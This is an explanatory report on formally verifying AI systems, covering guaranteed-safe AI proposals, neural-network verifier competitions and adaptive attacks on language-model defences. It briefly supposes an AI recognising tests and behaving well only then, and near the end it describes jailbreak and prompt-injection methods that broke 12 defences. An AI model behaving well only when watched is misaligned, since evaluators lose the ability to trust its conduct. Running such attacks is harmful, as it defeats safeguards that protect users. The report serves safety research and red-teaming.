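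The idea comes from ordinary hardware and software verification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers whether the system has that property in that environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim to be proved as

E, M ⊨ P,

where E is the environment, M the system and P the property, and the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

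Including the environment can make the specification much easier to write. A car's vision network is as hard to specify as Bollig's animal classifier, so Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. But the verifier then needs a model of the traffic, and they concede that in a city at rush hour it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

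### The case for guarantees about outcomes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extended this approach to much more capable AI, including systems more intelligent than people. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Clark Barrett of the Marabou team, and Christian Szegedy, who was first author on the 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

Supporters of this view start from the rules for aircraft and nuclear power plants, whose developers must provide evidence that serious failures are rare enough. Tests can provide such evidence only if conditions in use resemble those in the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But the rate may rise if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Advanced AI makes the problem worse, because it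 could recognise a test and behave well only then, and because its widespread use would change the world. Testers can also miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare the current state of AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, so the comparison supports mathematical modelling more directly than it supports formal proof.

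Like CaMeL, the approach doesn't necessarily require anyone to analyse the AI. If an AI proposes a plan, a design or a program, the verifier can check the proposal instead. Other people can also read and dispute the specification, and two countries that distrust each other could both check the same certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which depended partly on each side being able to verify what the other was doing.

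### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the effects stay acceptable according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

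One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would require the AI to reject any sequence that could help make a pathogen or toxin, and the verifier would check that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

They rank the ways to build each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

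| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-made causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
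| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
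| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Random search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

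Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. On this scale, a white-box attack such as PGD is close to level 5, while a sound proof about a network reaches level 9 for the property it covers. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

Designers can mix levels within a single system, for example by using strict physical models for its sensors and much looser ones for the people it deals with.

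### A controller in a loop

Control engineers already prove things about outcomes in small systems, where a few equations can serve as the world model. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and perfect steering would remove a fifth of this distance at each time step. A neural network does the steering imperfectly, so the distance after one step is

x′ = 0.8x + e,

where e is the effect of the network's error. The specification is that |x| never exceeds 1. Using a method such as bound propagation, a verifier shows that |e| is at most 0.1 whenever |x| is at most 1. Then

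|x′| ≤ 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9.

A vehicle that starts within a metre of the centre is therefore still within a metre after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the proof covers any length of time.

A function that establishes such a boundary is called a barrier certificate. It is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. The verifier shows that no step leads from a state where the function is zero or negative to one where it is positive. Here B(x) = |x| − 1 meets these conditions.

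A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. With perfect steering, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by 0.8. With the network's error, V is certain to fall only while 0.8|x| + 0.1 is less than |x|, which is when |x| is above 0.5. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle gets to about half a metre from the centre or closer. If it starts a metre away, it is at most about 0.55 metres away after ten steps.

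Realistic systems have more variables, and people may be unable to find a suitable function by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan of May 2026, Ammann describes training a neural network to be the certificate instead. A verifier then checks the conditions over a whole region of states, and any counterexample goes back into the search for a better certificate. This works because checking a certificate takes much less effort than finding one. Checking is also getting faster. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that a new technique can cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

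All the conclusions about the vehicle depend on the number 0.8. If the road is wet and the true coefficient is 0.95, the same calculation gives

|x′| ≤ 0.95 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.05,

and the vehicle can leave the permitted region in a single step. If the error stays at 0.1, the vehicle is 1.4 metres from the centre after ten steps and keeps drifting towards 2. The verifier has made no mistake, and the proof is still correct for the equation, but the equation doesn't describe this vehicle.

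A careful designer would model the coefficient as a range instead of a single number. If the range is 0.7 to 0.9, the worst case is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the proof still succeeds. It fails if the range extends above 0.9.

### What verifiers have proved about closed loops

In a closed loop, a controller's outputs change the system that supplies its next inputs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools that verify such loops. This edition tested four tools on 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers, including a cruise control, a drone and a docking spacecraft.

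The tools begin with a set that contains every permitted starting state. They bound the network's output over this set, put those bounds into the equations of motion, and compute a set containing every state the system could reach by the next control step. They repeat this for the new set. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so a tool that follows this schedule needs 50 rounds. All four tools proved the property, each in under four seconds.

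Any overestimate in one round enlarges the starting set for the next, and over many rounds the sets can become too large to be useful. When CORA analysed the spacecraft, ordinary simulations looked stable but the computed set grew explosively. No tool solved that benchmark. The drone has 12 state variables and needs 50 rounds. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six variables.

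Robust training can make a proof much easier. In a benchmark where a robot has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one with the same architecture that had been trained on sets of states instead of single points.

These are guarantees about physical behaviour, but the systems are small. Each controller has at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the properties cover at most 40 seconds of operation.

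The results also depend on easily overlooked details of the world model. One benchmark is a pendulum whose controller sets a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools proved that the pendulum enters a required range of angles within half a second and stays there for the next half-second. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that adjusts the torque continuously. In that model the same network fails, because from one corner of the starting region the pendulum doesn't reach the range in time.

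### Whether a world model can be good enough

The main objection is that no such equations exist for a human body or a society. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves. Even a perfect model of physics, they write, couldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers would have to infer from data with some uncertainty. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to a general AI.

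For human behaviour, they propose specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them, without predicting which one the person will choose. In a small example from the ARCH-COMP report, an aircraft system tells a pilot whether to climb or descend, and the pilot can usually follow the advice with one of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second stays out of the danger zone if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. It enters the zone if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings it closer to the other aircraft. The benchmark's specification requires safety for every sequence of choices, but tools that couldn't handle all the sequences were allowed to assume one of these two strategies.

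A proof that covers a larger set of behaviours is more trustworthy but harder to obtain. Seshia and colleagues warned that for cars in traffic, a very broad model of behaviour would probably produce too many false alarms to be useful. For example, no journey can be proved safe if the model allows any driver to swerve at any moment.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the uncertainty of its model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

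(1 − ε)^n.

This avoids overstating the guarantee, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With one step per second and ε = 0.001, it falls to 37% in under 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a model of an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. Software should also monitor whether events still match the model, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't.

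They also reply, more boldly, that an AI could only take control from people by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that no person can audit. The AI also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome.

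The most general reply from proponents of this view is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so accurately enough for a proof about an AI that advises governments or designs medicines.

### Harm and hardware

Writing the specification is also difficult, because harm is hard to define formally and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm also depends on facts about the person who follows it. Developers could specify a measurable proxy for harm instead, but a capable AI might find plans that meet the specification and still hurt people.

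Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also list narrower properties that are useful and much easier to state, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These examples are the most convincing part of their case, because they don't require a general definition of harm.

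Physical effects outside the model can defeat even a precise specification. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, and using hardware guaranteed to reveal tampering. This would close known gaps, but each extension needs its own physical model, which could also be incomplete.

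### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that started in mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let the AI's outputs take effect only with a mathematical guarantee. Nine teams worked on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the AI method the team uses, because it lacked safety guarantees.

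The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that faster progress has disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

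Funding has moved to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. In a later version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The change also moves the work to a field where world models are much easier to write, because a program's code largely determines what it does. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices later, but for now the programme will provide less evidence on whether guarantees can cover an AI that acts in the physical world.

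### Whether AI can write the proofs

The other obstacle has been the work that proofs require. A DARPA programme showed about a decade ago that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the software, according to Ammann.

AI might change this by searching for proofs. Because a small program can check the finished proof, the AI can be unreliable without making the result unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

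Early evidence comes from Google DeepMind, whose system AlphaProof Code verified parts of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says the project took four weeks. The system found no new weaknesses in those parts. When the researchers gave it older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the protocol couldn't be verified while they were present.

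That is fast for work of this kind, but it doesn't show how much AI lowers the cost. Google didn't disclose the project's cost, people guided and reviewed the key stages, and the team had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work. The project also left out the rest of the app.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, people will still have to check what has been proved. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is funding tools that would help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases before they rely on a proof.

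## Which networks can be verified, and at what cost

Verifiers can now answer every standard question about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in under two minutes each. They have also proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, yet they fail on many questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. So whether a deployed network can be verified depends on much more than its size.

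### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP gives the best evidence of what verifiers can do, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems. In 2025 they used 25 sets of problems, called benchmarks, with 16 in the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and nine in the extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it. The time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, so a tool had about 100 seconds per problem on a benchmark of 200 problems.

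The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so the highest possible total across the regular track's 16 benchmarks is 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. The other four tools scored between 593.3 and 987.2. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed four of the benchmarks, which may have helped it a little. Rankings can change quickly. NeuralSAT had finished last of eight tools a year earlier (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

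The competition continued in Lisbon in July 2026 with the same standard file formats, and the organisers again ran all the tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on nine of the 2025 benchmarks, using results published by Kaulen and colleagues. The last four rows come from the extended track.

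| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
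| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

These counts are not certified accuracies, because the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. For the transformers, they also exclude images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. "Unsolved" means only that the tool ran out of time on one machine.

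Running several verifiers on each problem may settle more cases than running one. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that each of the leading tools of 2022 solved problems that another could not. This advantage may have shrunk. When the organisers rescored the 2025 results with a small allowance for rounding errors, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint-best result on all 16 regular benchmarks.

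### Why size is a poor guide

The number of cases a verifier may have to consider depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide. A neuron is undecided if it could be active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others.

In VGG-16, a layer's parameter count can differ greatly from its neuron count. One layer near the end holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters but has only 4,096 neurons. The first layer has just 1,792 parameters but 3.2 million neurons, because it applies those parameters at every position in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

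The permitted change to the picture determines how many of those neurons matter. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a patch of three by three pixels, and there are 64 neurons for each position. If an attacker may change only one pixel, at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons can change. The benchmark had only 18 VGG-16 problems, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to every value in the picture, so a perfect result on it doesn't show that networks of this size can generally be verified.

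The size of ε has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron has 3,072 inputs with weights of average size 0.01, and its value on the original picture is 0.5. At ε = 1/255, the value can move by at most 0.12, so it stays between 0.38 and 0.62 and the neuron is always active. At ε = 8/255, the value can move by 0.96, so it could be anywhere from −0.46 to 1.46 and the neuron is undecided. An eightfold increase in ε can turn an easy problem into one with thousands of undecided neurons.

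Some specifications are easy to prove partly because they cover only very small changes to the input. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a working robot's camera.

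Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but neurons that were certain to be active or inactive become undecided. On a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The original networks included those from ACAS Xu, on which nnenum had solved every problem. This suggests that developers could make a network easier to verify by choosing a more convenient form that computes the same function.

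### Why transformers are harder

The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model in the data-poisoning experiments is about 170,000 times as large as the bigger one. Even with ε at only 1/255, the best verifier left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved.

One cause is the attention mechanism. For each token (an image patch, in a vision transformer), the network scores how relevant the other tokens are, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values.

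The verifier can easily fail to account for the attention weights adding up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight can then lie between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have a value of 10, their weighted average is always 10. But a verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow for both being 0.12 or both being 0.88, so it can prove only that the average lies between 2.4 and 17.6. Over several layers, errors of this kind can make the final bounds useless.

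Splitting also helps less with softmax than with ReLUs, because no finite number of splits makes softmax exactly linear. The verifier can only narrow the ranges until its bounds are tight enough. The attention scores are also hard to bound, because each one is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

The Vertex-Softmax method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi removes the error in the two-token example, because it bounds the weighted sum directly. It still treats the scores as independent. For the small transformer that tells 0 from 1, it certified 91.6% of correctly classified digits at ε = 0.02 but only 26.0% at 0.05. For one that recognises all ten digits, it certified 12.9% at 0.02. On a more complete transformer block trained on pictures of clothing, it raised the certified share at 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%.

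More tokens can also make certification harder. On artificial attention problems, the method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. However, a digit classifier with 49 tokens was easier to certify than one with 16. A language model may read many thousands of tokens, and these results give no evidence that current bounds would stay useful at that length.

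Text causes a further problem, because the number of possible prompts grows too fast with length for a verifier to check a language model on all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ prompts of just five tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier without access to a model's internals may need to query every one. They conclude that the set of prompts needs some structure, such as a grammar, that lets a verifier reason about many prompts at once.

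One proposal is to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton computes a number for each string by multiplying and adding the weights of its transitions. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. The construction, which covers a transformer with one layer, first rewrites the attention step as a network that reads one token at a time, then fits an automaton to that network's outputs.

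The fitting step runs into the same explosion. It uses a table with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows. The second half of the proposal is more practical for a large model. It tests statistically whether samples of the model's output fit a given automaton, but it gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

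### What more hardware can do

Most verifiers based on bound propagation need the whole calculation to fit in the memory of one graphics processor. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore tried two ways of splitting α,β-CROWN across two graphics processors.

The first method gives each processor half of every weight matrix and half of the matrices that hold the bounds, which cut the memory needed on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To avoid constant communication between the processors, it uses simple interval bounds inside each divided block. The resulting bounds matched the original ones almost exactly for a network with one such block, but were off by up to 5.6 with two blocks and by almost 800 with three. They were still correct, but bounds this loose will rarely prove anything.

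Their second method divides only the stored weights among the processors, which assemble each layer's full matrix just before they need it and discard it afterwards. The bounds are exactly the same as those from a single processor, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%. With this method they completed a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers in the competition.

They also found that once a verifier starts to split cases, most of its memory goes to the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for individual neurons, not to the weights. This is another reason why parameter count can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. Extra processors can't overcome the exponential growth in cases, because in the worst case doubling the hardware lets a verifier handle only one more undecided neuron in the same time.

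### Training networks that are easy to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. The simplest method, interval training, computes interval bounds on every score during training. Let l_y be the lower limit of the true label's score over the perturbation ball, and u_i the upper limit for each wrong label i. The training loss is then

L = −log [ e^(l_y) / (e^(l_y) + the sum of e^(u_i) over all wrong labels i) ].

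The interval loss is the cross-entropy for the worst combination of scores that the bounds allow. Suppose there are two labels, and on the original picture the true one scores 7 and the wrong one scores 3. The ordinary loss is about 0.02. If the bounds allow the true label's score to fall to 4 and the wrong label's to rise to 5, the interval loss is 1.31, and training changes the weights to separate the two ranges.

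Adversarial training approaches the same goal from the other side. PGD finds one bad point in the ball, so its loss may be lower than the true worst case. The interval loss can only be equal to the worst case or higher:

loss found by PGD ≤ true worst loss ≤ interval loss.

A network with a low interval loss is therefore provably robust on that example, and the proof takes very little computation. However, training has to keep the intervals narrow as well as get the labels right. If each layer triples the width of the intervals, six layers multiply it by 729. Training can prevent this by keeping the weights small, but small weights also make it harder for the network to tell similar pictures apart.

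Newer methods try to limit this loss. Some combine PGD training with a small amount of interval loss. The α,β-CROWN team did this for one of the competition's transformers, giving the interval part a weight of 0.01. CORA's developers train on zonotopes, which are tighter than intervals. Other researchers run branch and bound during training.

For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 under ℓ∞, a developer who wants a proof of robustness still has to accept a much less accurate classifier. By 2024, the best published certified accuracy at this limit was roughly 40%, from networks that labelled little more than half of ordinary pictures correctly. The best robust accuracy under attack is 73.71%, from a network that labels 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly. A better attack could lower the 73.71% but not the 40%, because the 40% is proven.

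The competition's transformers show a similar loss of accuracy at smaller limits. They label only 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although their small size probably explains part of this. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that training language models to limit how fast their outputs change can solve the problem. They argue that attention must switch sharply between tokens, which such limits would prevent.

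Supporters of proof can reply that CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is an unusually demanding test, since some pictures within that limit no longer show the original object. A controller with five inputs and a narrow permitted range may lose little or no accuracy.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

A proof is unreliable if the verifier is wrong. Verification theory normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors can add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

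In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of scores. The official ranking uses the set that counts a counterexample only if it violates the specification, with no tolerance, when the organisers rerun the network. The other set also accepts counterexamples that miss by no more than a millionth.

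The choice makes a large difference to some tools' scores. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of 200 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Under the strict rule, both received full credit. With the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, and its score fell from 1,900 to −1,140. NNV may have used its statistical method here, which would explain how it covered so many problems and why some answers were wrong.

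The organisers also included benchmarks built to expose faulty verifiers. One consists of 100 logical formulas translated into networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the right answers are known beforehand. NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN got all 100 right. Another, SoundnessBench, has 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of these problems and NeuralSAT for 12.

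These false proofs earned points under the strict rule but lost 150 points each with the tolerance. This difference suggests that some of the hidden counterexamples break the specification only by a tiny margin, so some of the errors may come from rounding rather than faulty reasoning. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team designed the benchmark.

Across the regular track, the lenient rule revealed 20 wrong answers from CORA, 19 from NNV, 17 from NeuralSAT, two from PyRAT, and none from α,β-CROWN or nnenum. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving anything, had 437 wrong answers. On the sentence classifiers, about half of the properties it reported as proved were false.

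Errors can also come from software that the verifier's developers didn't write. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou gave unsound results on the vision transformer benchmark in 2024. Marabou had passed the problem to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where one was expected. A rival team noticed the mistake. The benchmark was poorly suited to catching it because its designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

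Several measures can reduce these risks. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding. An engineer can require the property to hold with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce checkable certificates, like Marabou's.

### When the verified network is not the deployed one

Researchers often simplify a network before they verify it, and a proof about the simplified version doesn't carry over to the original. For the competition, they replaced one kind of normalisation in the transformers with another that is easier to handle, and replaced the core of a well-known object detector with a much smaller one. For a system that looks up entries in a database, they replaced several cooperating networks with one larger network, because verifiers couldn't handle the step that chooses which network to use.

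In other cases the proof covers only the last part of a system. The sentence benchmark includes tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the researchers shorten the list to 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies it. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. The verifier checks that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

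This is a clever way to get a guarantee about language, but nobody has proved that the large model will place a new rewording inside the box. α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 properties, even though the classifiers had undergone adversarial training on these boxes. Some of these counterexamples may be points that no real sentence would produce.

### Aircraft and regulation

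Verification has made the clearest progress on small networks that control machines. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems, with four properties checked on each of 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. In the original experiments, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

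Engineers can now try this with commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes an example that has been available since the company's first release of 2026. The example is one step in a longer guide to verifying and deploying the networks.

Collins Aerospace supplied networks that read several sensors over time and estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, so that an airline can replace the part when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. The company wrote three kinds of specification: the estimate must stay stable when some readings change by 5% to 40%, move in the expected direction when readings shift steadily, and fall within a stated range for certain ranges of inputs. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving that the specification held in 39 and finding counterexamples in 23.

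As with ACAS Xu, engineers can say in advance what a sensible answer looks like. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning for use in aircraft.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. Once it applies, high-risk AI systems will need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate. The article doesn't require a formal proof or set a perturbation limit or minimum certified accuracy. The maker of a small aircraft controller could offer a proof as part of its evidence, while the developer of a large language model would have to rely mostly on testing with attacks, statistical evidence and restrictions on what the model can do.

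## Whether defences for language models have held up

Exact verification doesn't work on large language models, so confidence in their defences depends on how hard people have tried to break them. As with image classifiers, these tests are convincing only if the attacks are adaptive, meaning designed to beat the specific defence. When researchers used adaptive attacks on 12 published language-model defences, none of them held. Some companies' layered systems have since become much harder to break, but they can still be broken.

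### How text changes the problem

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the model's answer is harmful. Most studies leave this to a second language model, called the judge. Rando and colleagues describe how using a judge can distort the results. Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also get a near-perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

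Judges sometimes refuse to grade an answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate of attacks written in fluent text by seven to nine percentage points against each defence.

Without a perturbation ball, researchers also lose a useful check, the rule that an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because automated attacks on them are already unlimited and still often fail on models that people can break by hand.

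When automatic attacks on language models fail, it is partly because text is discrete. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which small change to those numbers would help the attacker. But the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any real token, and the nearest real one may have a different effect. The search is therefore slow. GCG, the automatic search for jailbreaks, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token addition to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such additions, so the search covers almost none of them. Image attacks often need only ten or a few hundred steps.

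The search also needs a goal that a computer can measure. Researchers often use an answer that begins by agreeing to help as a stand-in for a harmful answer, but a model can begin that way and then write something useless. People can judge each answer and try a different idea, which helps explain why they still find attacks that automated methods miss.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack: a gradient-based method like GCG, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write successful attacks, a search that repeatedly varies the best attacks found so far, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the attack that seemed most likely to succeed, and they checked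 the successes by hand in case the scoring had counted a failed attack as a success.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text reminds the model of the user's request or tells it to refuse harmful ones | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Developers train the model to resist a collection of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%; MetaSecAlign 96%; StruQ every case tested |
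| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | MELON 95%; Data Sentinel every case tested |

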